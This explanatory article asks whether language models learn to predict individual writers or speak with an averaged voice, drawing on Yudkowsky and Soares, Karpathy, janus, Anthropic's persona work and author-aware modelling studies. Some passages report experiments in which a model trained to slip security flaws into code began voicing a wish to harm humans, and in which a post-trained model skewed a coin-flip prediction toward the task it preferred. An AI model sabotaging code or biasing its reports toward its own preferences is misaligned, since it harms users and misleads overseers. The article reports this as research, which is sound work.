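# Do language models learn to predict individual people or an average human voice?

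## What next-token prediction is, and what the dispute is about

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn to do this from an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. These writers include novelists, journalists, programmers and teenagers on forums, and their styles differ. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns to predict individual writers or to produce some average of them all.

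On the individual view, the better a model can tell writers apart, the better it does in training, because the next word always comes from a particular person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, say that models "aren't trained to imitate averages" (*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*).

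On the aggregate view, a model that learns from everyone at once becomes a blend of them, and every user gets answers from that same blend. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in November 2024 that asking an AI something is like asking "the average data labeler". Data labelers are the people who supply the example answers that models learn from.

### How a model learns to predict

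A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The text a model uses to make a prediction is its context. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the context "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their simplified model gives "all" a 44% probability of being the next token, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To write text, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

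Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is this guessing game played over a vast collection of documents. At each position the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and the training software looks up the token that the author really wrote. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{the token that came next} \mid \text{context})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 50%, and 3.00 if it gave it 5%. Every further tenfold cut in that probability adds another 2.3, so the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty doesn't depend on how the model divided the rest of its probability among the wrong tokens. The model then predicts the following token, using the author's actual text and not its own guess. The software averages the penalties and adjusts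 the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, in whatever direction would have made the average smaller. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer to each prediction is the token that comes next in it.

For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) built a website where people guessed each token in random passages of web text before the site revealed it. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right, while GPT-3 got 56%. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliar fragments may explain part of it. The models tested are now old and small. *To model human linguistic prediction, make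 LLMs less superhuman*, a 2025 paper, looks for ways to make models worse at next-token prediction so that their predictions resemble a human reader's.

Even GPT-3 ranked a wrong token first 44% of the time. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is therefore how to use the context to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which "three course menu" could follow the last few words, but "beer" and "wine" become more likely if the earlier text describes friends in a bar. A spelling mistake or a bit of slang can also shift the probabilities, by hinting at who is writing. How much models use such hints is part of the dispute.

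### From base model to assistant

Most pretraining text comes from the web. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual raw material, Common Crawl, as a series of snapshots, each with billions of pages, to which developers add more carefully chosen sources. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues documents. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with four more questions, as if the page were an exam paper.

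A base model can already work as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that if the input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. The model is still only predicting what comes next in that kind of document. One early version of this method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

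Developers then change the model itself, in a process called post-training. In the textbook account, this begins with instruction tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss on a special collection of requests and good responses. In the next step, preference alignment, a judge, usually a person, compares two possible continuations and accepts one, and training pushes the model towards it. The target is now the continuation a judge prefers rather than the one a writer wrote. Current recipes have more steps. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with saved copies released from six stages: pretraining, "mid-training", an extension to longer contexts, and three rounds of post-training. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that developers trained early models such as GPT-2 on prediction alone, and that they also train newer ones on solving mathematics problems correctly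 and producing answers that another AI model rates highly.

Post-training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, so the resulting assistant is a different model, and a finding about the base model may not hold for it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists as one of the six the idea that the assistant is a base model with a polite filter on top.

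### Author, user and persona

The phrase "predicting people" can refer to several different people, and the dispute often runs them together.

An author is whoever wrote the text the model is predicting. In pretraining, the author might be Virginia Woolf or someone who explained a tax form on a message board in 2011. Most pretraining text comes from authors who will never use the model.

A user is the person now talking to the model. Suppose a student pastes in her essay and asks an assistant whether the argument holds up. She wrote part of the context, so in a small way she is also an author, but the words the model has to produce next belong to a persona, meaning a character or described person whose words someone asks or leads the model to produce. Marks and colleagues use the term broadly, to cover Barack Obama when a model continues one of his speeches, two scheming colleagues in a story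 about an office, and the Assistant, the helpful character whose lines a chatbot supplies. They distinguish the Assistant from the model that produces it, as a theatregoer distinguishes Hamlet from the actor.

A model that succeeds with one of these people will not automatically succeed with the others. Pretraining directly trains a model to continue a forum post in its author's manner. Predicting what the student will type next is a closely related skill, though a chatbot seldom has to use it. Giving her feedback that suits her is a different skill, which the loss on old web pages does not measure.

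### Three meanings of "average"

Suppose a survey asks people to rate the taste of coriander from 1 to 7, and half answer 1 while the other half answer 7. The mean of their answers, called the item mean, is 4, a rating nobody gave.

The population blend is the probability distribution that comes from weighting every author's habits by how common such authors are. Here it puts half its weight on 1, half on 7 and none on 4. Every draw from it is an answer that some real person would give, so the population blend of a quarrelsome forum is quarrelsome rather than bland. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes base models in roughly this way. To produce a line of dialogue, in this account, a model picks a speaker who plausibly fits the context, then picks that speaker's words. When the context gives little information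 about the speaker, many candidates remain plausible.

A finished assistant, by contrast, might answer 4 every time if asked about coriander a thousand times, or explain every time that tastes vary. This is an aggregate voice, meaning one manner or set of opinions that a model produces by default for everybody. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) uses the term "average persona" for something close to this, output that reflects the typical behaviour of a population but loses the variation around it. Karpathy's average is narrower because his population is the labelers, not the internet.

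A model can also match the blend without predicting individuals well. If it answered 1 or 7 at random, each half the time, it would reproduce the results of the coriander survey but be right about any given respondent only half the time. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) includes this caution about its own results. Its models, given short descriptions of people, reproduced several patterns in how human participants rated political material, but the experiment compared only overall patterns and did not test whether the models predicted individual participants correctly.

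### What training rewards, what the model represents, what it says

We can work out much of what training rewards by analyzing the loss mathematically. Learning what the model represents internally requires experiments, because training keeps whatever weights lower the loss and does not prescribe a method. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes an example. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where the next line break will fall in a page of text, a literal case of next-token prediction. They found that the model tracks its position in the line using coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, which nobody would have guessed from the formula for the loss.

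A model's output depends partly on the software that draws each token from the model's probabilities. The software can first sharpen those probabilities with a setting called temperature. It divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the word "all" starts with a probability of 44%, which rises to 59% at a temperature of 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. The model's weights stay the same, but a reader who saw only the output at 0.1 would conclude that the model gives every other word almost no probability.

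The answers to these questions can differ within a single exchange. Kang and colleagues used records of a travel-planning task in which one person plays a traveller with a private list of ten wishes, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other side opens by asking how the traveller is doing. The human traveller replied that they were all right, thanks. A base model in the traveller's place gave much the same reply. A post-trained model, instructed to continue the conversation as the user, said it was good and immediately asked for COVID-friendly places to visit with outdoor seats. Post-trained models in this role generally put roughly three to seven times as many wishes into each message as people or base models did.

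Both kinds of model had gone through pretraining, which rewards predicting what a person in that position would type, but their replies were very different. The pushy reply doesn't show what the post-trained model represents internally. The model may still accurately represent how people respond to "how are you" but have learned in post-training not to use that representation.

The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what pretraining rewards, and Karpathy is talking about what a finished assistant says, so they could both be right. There is a real disagreement, though, about what causes the average voice. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* attributes it to the training loss itself, arguing that maximising the probability of human text favours mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones. Lin thinks it is a mistake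 to conclude that this loss makes bland output inevitable, and attributes most of the blandness to low temperature, post-training and the standard prompts that companies give their assistants.

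## The case that models are trained to predict individuals

The best-known argument that models learn to predict individuals began as an argument about how intelligent a text predictor could become. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) was responding to some engineers' claim that a model trained on human writing could never get smarter than the people who wrote it. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and guessing the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether human intelligence would be enough.

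He didn't think so. The internet probably contains a list that gives the product of two large prime numbers and then the primes. The writer only had to pick the primes and multiply them, but a predictor has to recover the primes from the product, which is vastly harder. The results section of a scientific paper is hard to predict for a similar reason. Researchers write it after running the experiment, while the predictor has to guess how the experiment came out.

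Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who makes up random words on request and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker could have said anything, but the predictor has to give a high probability to "mongo" in particular, perhaps after reading everything the speaker ever posted on social media. Yudkowsky didn't think GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, could do this. But he guessed that for any mind that could, most of the work would be figuring out exactly who was talking.

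### The actress in the bar

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the point about people with the example of an excellent actress who has to learn to predict what every drunk in one particular bar will say. She has to get Alice right, and also Carol, who is just as drunk but says different things, so a good impression of a typical drunk isn't enough.

They ask whether all this practice would make the actress drunk, and they think it would do the opposite. If she were drunk, her thinking would get sloppy and she might mix up Alice and Carol. Suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a model's weights. Any adjustment that made her drunk would make her predictions worse, so the adjuster would learn to avoid it.

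People sometimes predict each other by putting themselves in the same state of mind. To guess how Alice will act when she is angry, a friend can let part of himself get angry and notice what he feels like doing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because the friend's brain has the same basic structure as Alice's, whereas a language model starts out with nothing in common with the people it has to predict and must learn about all of them from text. They expect it to find other methods, such as keeping track of many possibilities at once.

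### From the loss to the individual

The argument starts from the fact that each training target is the token that actually came next in some document, not an average of what a thousand people would have written at that point. This is true even when the document has no single author, as with a Wikipedia article written by forty people or a server log written by none.

A model that can tell writers apart will also have a lower loss, as long as the writers would continue differently and the context contains some clue about which of them is writing. In the coriander survey, a model with no information about the respondent does best by splitting its probability evenly between 1 and 7. If the respondent has already complained that coriander tastes of soap, a model that uses this clue can put nearly all its probability on 1, and its loss on that answer falls from 0.69 towards zero. Yudkowsky and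 Soares are right that the answers a model is trained on aren't averages, but the mix of answers across the population is still the best prediction when the context has no clues about the writer. For many tokens the writer's identity hardly matters, because nearly everyone would continue the same way, as with "Kenya" after "Nairobi, the capital of".

A text can give clues about its writer without including personal details. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas treats each writer as an agent with beliefs and desires who forms an intention to communicate something and then writes. Documents contradict one another, but each is fairly coherent, so the beginning of a document narrows down what its author could believe and want. His example is a text that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, and it is presumably false, but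 to continue the text plausibly, a model needs some ability to predict what else a person who believes it would believe.

The author in this account is hypothetical, since the model needs a set of beliefs that fit together but not one that belongs to a real person. A model could therefore tell writers apart without knowing them as individuals. Suppose the regulars in the bar fall into five types, and knowing someone's type is as useful for predicting their next word as knowing their name. The loss would then reward the actress for learning the five types, but learning about Alice in particular wouldn't improve her predictions any further. Knowing Alice helps only where she differs from her type and the context gives a sign that she is the one speaking. A model can gain a lot from knowing a politician with thousands of published speeches, but for someone who left four comments on a gardening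 forum in 2013, a good guess at the type probably provides most of the benefit. Experiments are needed to determine how finely real models distinguish people.

The claim that predicting many people differs from being one of them doesn't follow from the loss, which depends only on the model's probabilities and not on how it arrived at them. Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with the point about sloppy thinking. That point is persuasive for drunkenness, which impairs thought, but it is less obviously true of a dry sense of humour.

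*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 dialogue by Zack M. Davis, examines this weakness. One character, Simplicia, asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. Researchers who looked inside small networks that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 is 3, found that the networks did do the arithmetic, by placing the numbers around a circle and using trigonometry. Her opponent, Doomimir, replies that arithmetic is entirely knowledge, whereas a person's drunkenness is separate from their knowledge, and only the knowledge helps with prediction. Simplicia answers that it doesn't matter whether the actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character.

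Simplicia seems to be right on whether models predict individuals, because an actress who predicted Alice perfectly would be just as good a predictor if she had to get drunk to do it. How she does it still matters a great deal to someone worried about what a powerful AI might do when it drops the character.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked a related question: does a model do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it? He suggested testing whether a model forecasts the outcome of a news story better when it predicts the outcome directly or when it predicts the written reasoning of a person trying to work it out. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability must come from copying steps people use when they think. Christiano expected that a good enough predictor wouldn't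 really need the human steps, but that AI would transform the world well before it reached that point. Until then, he thought, only experiments could settle the question.

### Simulators and casts of characters

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling models of this kind simulators. In this picture, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like objects that move according to those laws. Just as a student's wrong answers on an exam aren't errors in physics, a foolish character in a model's output doesn't show that the model can't produce a clever one.

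Janus agrees with Yudkowsky that a model is distinct from the characters it produces, and that a predictor can be more capable than anyone it predicts. But janus sees no need to think of the model as an actress with wishes of her own apart from her roles. During pretraining, the model's predictions never affect the text that follows, because the software always continues with the real author's words. Training therefore doesn't push the model to develop wishes about what happens next. Janus also puts less weight on real individuals. Most prompts people type into a model never appeared in its training data, but it still has to continue them, so it must be able to produce people who never existed.

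Yudkowsky ends *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by denying that GPTs are simulators. He doubts that a model becomes able to act like anybody and then just picks whom to act like. He points out that a person who can predict how a flint will chip doesn't do it by having a mind that behaves like flint. Christiano also thought that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a bad description of how GPT works. But a reviewer who returned to the post in 2024 complained that it never argues for the claim in its title. It gives reasons to think the training task is a prediction task, which hardly anyone disputes, and then draws a conclusion about what kind of thing the trained model is.

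Anthropic's persona selection model, published in February 2026, builds on work by janus and Andreas. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a language model a probability distribution over personas, and that post-training then works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant. When developers train the model to give a certain reply, versions of the Assistant that would give that reply become more probable. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can also shift which Assistant appears.

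The persona account explains some strange experimental results. Researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. On this account, the training raised the probability that the Assistant was malicious, since malicious people are more likely to sabotage code. When the researchers changed the training prompts so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, the model showed no such malice in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century.

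These experiments are good evidence that models learn which traits go together in people. However, a saboteur and a Victorian birdwatcher are types. Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, an article about where the Assistant's character comes from, describes pretraining as learning to simulate heroes, villains, philosophers, programmers and almost every other "character archetype". An archetype is closer to the typical drunk than to Alice. Marks and colleagues also think that predicting a forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals and writing styles, so their theory allows for individuals. Their evidence doesn't show how many of the characters that models simulate are individuals and how many are types.

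Anthropic also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares about what such training produces. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, calls human-like behaviour the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour masks something unknown and not very human.

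The two sides are partly talking about different things. Marks and colleagues apply human psychology to the Assistant but are wary of applying it to the network that produces the Assistant. They leave open whether the network has aims of its own. The possibilities range from an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop, to something like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims.

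One experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on how well a post-trained assistant predicts people. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the user reported the result, and the model had to continue it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across fifty versions of the message, which varied the tasks and how they were assigned to heads and tails, the post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

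The next word in that message was the user's, so a good predictor would have given both outcomes of the coin flip equal probability. Post-training had shifted the model's prediction towards the outcome the Assistant would have preferred. Coin flips are a small and artificial case, but they show that post-training can degrade a skill rewarded in pretraining.

### What a limited network will learn

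The most detailed objection to Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is a comment on it by Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher. Kulveit accepts the main conclusion, that learning to predict the internet needn't stop at human-level intelligence. But he rejects much of the reasoning, arguing that what the loss rewards "in principle tells you very little" about what a model will do. People would benefit enormously from predicting winning lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn little about human minds from the size of that reward.

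Every real network has limited weights and limited computation per token, so it has to use them where they reduce the loss most. Kulveit calls this problem "cognitive economy". He thinks a mind that could give "mongo" a 20% probability would be far beyond even superintelligence. A smart but limited mind would recognise a list of random words and not waste much effort on it.

Kulveit makes a similar point about predicting people's mistakes. Some mistakes are random, and trying to predict them is futile. Others are systematic, and often the simplest way to predict those is to copy the process that produces them. If Alice always forgets to carry the one, a model can predict her sums by adding the way she does. This counts against the claim that predicting a person is very different from being one, since the simplest way to predict at least some habits would be to reproduce them.

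His objection suggests that a model will learn the personal differences that are common, appear in the context and take little capacity to represent. It would learn British spelling and the style of a famous columnist, but not the private associations that lead one person from "ringa" to "mongo". A larger network can represent finer distinctions, so it would learn more of these differences.

During the 2024 review, a defender of the post replied that Kulveit had answered a claim the post didn't make. The defender agreed that the lowest possible loss tells us little about the loss a particular system will reach, which depends more on the limits of the network. But the post was about whether the objective stops rewarding improvement once a model gets as good as a human, and the defender said it doesn't. Both points seem correct. Training pushes models towards telling people apart, and that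 push continues past the limit of a human reader's ability, but we can't work out from the formula how far a given model has moved in that direction.

### Is predicting people harder than being one?

Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit thought this compared two different kinds of thing, because one can always get better at predicting text, while being a human means performing at some particular level.

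He added that human brains are predictors too. They work partly to reduce errors in predicting what the senses will report next, and he argued that doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the particle collider that found the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to form a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares the terms used in the two fields. Writers about AI describe a simulator trained on predictive loss, while theorists of the brain describe the same thing as a generative model that minimises prediction error. Astral Codex Ten likewise describes next-token prediction as the most powerful of the learning algorithms that shape people. If that is right, training on prediction can't by itself explain why a model would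 think differently from a human. The explanation would have to come from the network's structure, its limits and the data it sees.

Christiano illustrated the point about difficulty with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random wins a third of the time, and the difficulty of perfect play doesn't make that program impressive. By the same reasoning, he thought predicting text as well as GPT-4 did was probably much easier than matching humans at what humans do.

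Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting only the argument that models which imitate human text can't become smarter than the text. He agreed that the broader comparison of the two tasks would be false, and said he hadn't meant to make it. He later endorsed another commenter's reading, that the prediction task is harder than being a human who does it only as well as humans do.

His claim holds on this reading, but it is about the absence of a ceiling and doesn't establish that a model will learn to predict any particular person. It also concerns only the prediction of human text, and the 2024 reviewer already considered that question academic because developers were adding synthetic data and training on human feedback.

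### From predicting authors to suiting users

Yudkowsky and Soares use the actress to argue that a model need not be human-like inside, even if its words sound human. They imagine a company training a model only on the kind things people have said. They write that its words might move them to tears, but they would still regard it as a performance. Their argument does not address whether an assistant can adapt to the person it is talking to.

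Applying this to personalisation requires two further assumptions. The ability to tell people apart would have to survive post-training, and the coin-flip experiment gives some reason for caution about that. The context would also have to contain enough about the user, which is more likely when a novelist has shared half a chapter than when someone asks how long to boil an egg.

Even if the model has inferred a lot about the user, whether the Assistant's replies take that into account depends on what post-training rewarded. If post-training rewarded giving everyone the same advice, the Assistant could do so despite what the model had inferred about each user.

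## The case that models speak with an aggregate voice

If assistants give everyone much the same advice, someone's idea of good advice must have shaped it. Andrej Karpathy's version of the aggregate view is about whose idea that was.

### The average data labeler

After someone suggested asking an AI how to run the government, Karpathy wrote that people who ask an AI such questions are really consulting "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the post on his blog.

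According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*, Karpathy explained the idea with a request for the top ten sights in Amsterdam. If labelers answered similar questions, the model learned to answer as they did. Otherwise, it produces something statistically similar to their answers to other questions. Karpathy said that someone who wants advice on running a government might as well pay "Mary from Ohio" $10 to work on the question for half an hour. Mary would also have to follow the AI company's hundred-page manual on answering such questions. Karpathy thinks assistants so often call controversial questions debated because the companies tell labelers to do so.

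The manual makes the case for an aggregate voice stronger than averaging alone would. Mary and a labeler in Nairobi may disagree about nearly everything, but if they follow the same instructions, much of the difference between them is gone from their answers before the model is trained on them. Their answers are a bit like articles written to a newspaper's house style.

The voice can still vary by subject. Companies hire doctors to answer medical questions, and Karpathy mentioned the mathematician Terence Tao as someone who helps with mathematics. An assistant might therefore sound like a doctor when it answers questions about rashes and like Mary when it answers questions about government. But nothing in this account would make it sound different to different users who ask the same question.

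This labeling happens in post-training, so Karpathy's remark doesn't settle what the model learned in pretraining from people who never saw the manual. The remark also covers less of post-training than it used to. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards had become a major new stage. A program checks the model's answers to math or coding problems, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones, so nobody has to write an example answer. Labelers probably still strongly influence tone and opinions, since no program can check an answer about how to run a government.

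By then Karpathy was recommending a way around the default voice. He advised people to ask a model which group of people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say, instead of asking what the model thinks. A model hasn't spent time forming an opinion the way a person does, he wrote, so there is no "you" to ask. Quotewise's *Don't think of LLMs as entities but as simulators* reproduces the post, and Blockchain News' *Understanding LLMs as Simulators* dates it to 7 December 2025. A model will still answer a question addressed to "you", but with a personality implied by the statistics of its fine-tuning data. That personality is again the average labeler, who is here one of many characters the model can produce.

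This advice is also the obvious reply to his 2024 post, since a model can write in voices other than its default. Karpathy (2026) later described spending four hours using a model to improve the argument of a draft blog post, which he then found very convincing. When he asked the model to argue the opposite, it convinced him of that instead. He concluded that models may voice an opinion when asked but can argue in almost any direction. The story shows that an assistant's stated opinion doesn't limit what it can argue. It is weaker evidence that the assistant can speak as many different people, because one person, such as a good barrister, can also argue either side.

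Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, objected to the simulator advice in *AI #146* (2025). He said he would ask the model directly by default, and that asking what others would say has become less effective as models have improved. His objection is about which method gets better answers, and models could still be able to produce other voices. But a user who types a plain question gets the default voice, and there is evidence that post-training also narrows the range of what models write.

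### A summary of everybody's writing

Karpathy has also described models in terms of everyone whose writing goes into pretraining, not only the labelers. In an October 2025 blog post, quoted in lnebres's *speaking with ghosts*, he called them "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents".

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They see models as a technology for using information that other people have accumulated, and argue that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. They compare models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and elections.

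These institutions all summarise information. A market price reflects what many buyers and sellers know and want, so someone buying copper can respond to a flooded mine in Chile without hearing about it. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning that they leave out details that nobody can recover from the summary. They think a language model is a lossy summary of the text it learned from. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs.

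Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. A national market needed standard grades so that buyers could trust the grade without inspecting the grain. The grades ignored differences within each category, and the owners of the grain elevators took advantage of this by mixing just enough good grain into a poor batch to qualify it for a better grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that looked so technical.

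The corresponding worry for language models is about unusual people. Farrell and colleagues point out that training aims for accuracy "on average", so models tend to be least accurate in situations that are rare in the training data. The 2026 essay adds that a model may give no sign that it has reached a case it handles badly. The *Science* article asks whether this will make culture more uniform, and compares the question with older arguments about markets. Max Weber feared that economic and bureaucratic organisation would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought trade would expose people to other ways of living.

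Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes how the averaging happens. Most prompts are new to the model, so it has to treat them as similar to contexts that appeared in its data. Shalizi compares this to what the statistician Andrew Gelman calls partial pooling.

Partial pooling is easiest to see in a survey. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the average coriander rating in each of several hundred villages, and the average across all of them is 4. In one village only two people answered, and both said 7. Two answers aren't much to go on, so the researcher pulls the estimate for that village towards 4. A common formula gives the village's own answers a weight of

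$$\frac{n}{n+k}$$

where *n* is the number of answers and *k* sets the strength of the pull. With *k* = 8, the two answers get a weight of 20% and the estimate is 4.6. If 200 people in the village had answered, all with 7, their weight would be 96% and the estimate 6.9.

A language model doesn't use this formula, but Shalizi thinks its smoothing has a similar effect and implicitly determines which distinctions the model ignores. In this more precise version of the aggregate view, a model would blend people most when it has learned little about writers like them. For example, it would make the person who left four comments on a gardening forum sound more like the other gardeners.

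However, a summary can keep its parts distinct. A copper price is a single number, so nobody can recover the individual buyers from it. A language model gives different probabilities for each context, so a prompt that describes an angry buyer can produce different text from one that describes a cheerful seller. Shalizi's own comparison with a library catalogue suggests that a summary can work this way, since a catalogue summarises a library without blending the books. In *ChatGPT Simulacrum*, the blogger Domenic objects to another comparison that Farrell and colleagues use, of a model to a blurry compressed image of the web. Domenic prefers to think of the model as a simulator and ChatGPT as one of its characters.

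Farrell and colleagues accept much of this. They suggest that people could "harvest the diversity of the cultural perspectives" in models, for instance by having models with different perspectives debate. They add that this may require new systems that make the personas as diverse as real societies. The 2026 essay also notes that someone with access to a model and its training data can trace an output to particular texts and their authors. So individual writers do influence a model's output, though that doesn't mean the model can tell them apart.

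Their view therefore fits the population blend better than a single aggregate voice. Its main challenge to the individual view is the claim that models tend to predict rare people as if they were more typical.

### The missing author

Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, trace the problem to how developers arrange training data. Developers normally shuffle the documents, and the model processes each one independently. If a woman wrote forty restaurant reviews, they appear at forty unrelated points in training, and unless she signed them, nothing marks them as the work of one person. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, but Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a mask that stops the model from using one document to predict another.

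Soni and colleagues use the term "ecological fallacy" for treating texts by one person as if they were independent of each other, though it more often means drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In an earlier paper, *Large Human Language Models* (2023), Soni, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that a model that does not account for authors can be seen as treating everyone's documents as the work of "a single universal author".

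Their alternative is human language modelling, which predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the document and also from what the same person wrote before:

$$\Pr(W_t \mid U_{t-1}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(w_{t,i} \mid w_{t,1:i-1},\, U_{1:t-1})$$

Here *W*ₜ is the author's document number *t*, *w*ₜ,ᵢ is its *i*-th token, and *U* is the author's earlier writing. *U* changes over time because people's moods and circumstances change. If *U* is the same for everybody, it gives the model no information about the author, and the formula becomes ordinary next-token prediction. In practice, the 2026 study joins an author's documents in date order, with a marker between them, which changes the context but not the loss.

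Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, first tried this on a small model based on GPT-2, using Facebook posts and tweets by about 100,000 people. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. For people who weren't in the training data, perplexity was 48.5 after ordinary training on the same posts and 26.1 after training with author history. That is a very large drop in the average loss, about 0.62. But the ordinary model was given only one message at a time, so some of the gain may have come from having more text of the same kind as context, whoever wrote it.

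The 2026 study tested whether a larger model would still benefit. It used Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights, and a collection of 7 million documents by 117,656 authors. The documents included tweets, blogs, books, product reviews and posts on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The researchers evaluated the models on eight tasks. Six involved classifying a single text, by guessing how many stars a reviewer gave or what view or feeling a tweet expressed. The other two involved guessing a blogger's age and, from five options, their occupation.

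In the simplest test, the researchers left Llama unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal numbers. They repeated this with HU-Llama, a version they had further pretrained on documents grouped by author. Most scores below are F1, which balances false alarms against missed cases, with a maximum of 100. The score for age is the correlation between the estimate and the blogger's real age.

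| Task | Llama, no author history | Llama, with history | HU-Llama, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.0 | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| Business reviews | 66.0 | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| Book reviews | 59.9 | 57.8 | 61.9 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| Stance of a tweet | 64.3 | 63.0 | 67.1 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 62.0 | 61.4 | 62.9 |
| Occupation | 47.5 | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| Age (correlation) | 0.826 | 0.853 | 0.858 |

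Adding author history to unmodified Llama lowered its scores on all six tasks about a single text, but the drops were statistically significant only for the four kinds of review. It raised the scores on the two tasks about occupation and age. In those two tasks, the model without history processed each blog post separately and combined the guesses, so the gain came from processing the posts together.

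This pattern makes sense if the model has trouble separating a person's habits from what they said on other occasions. A blogger's occupation usually stays the same from post to post, so every post helps, but a reviewer's star rating changes each time, and an old complaint about a different restaurant can mislead the model. Soni and colleagues describe a customer who was delighted by their first Chinese meal and gave it four stars. A model that read only this review predicted four stars, but one that also read the customer's long history of complaints predicted one. History did help a model classify a tweet about family planning in foreign aid as for or against atheism. The tweet didn't mention religion, but the user's earlier tweets objected to religious groups in schools.

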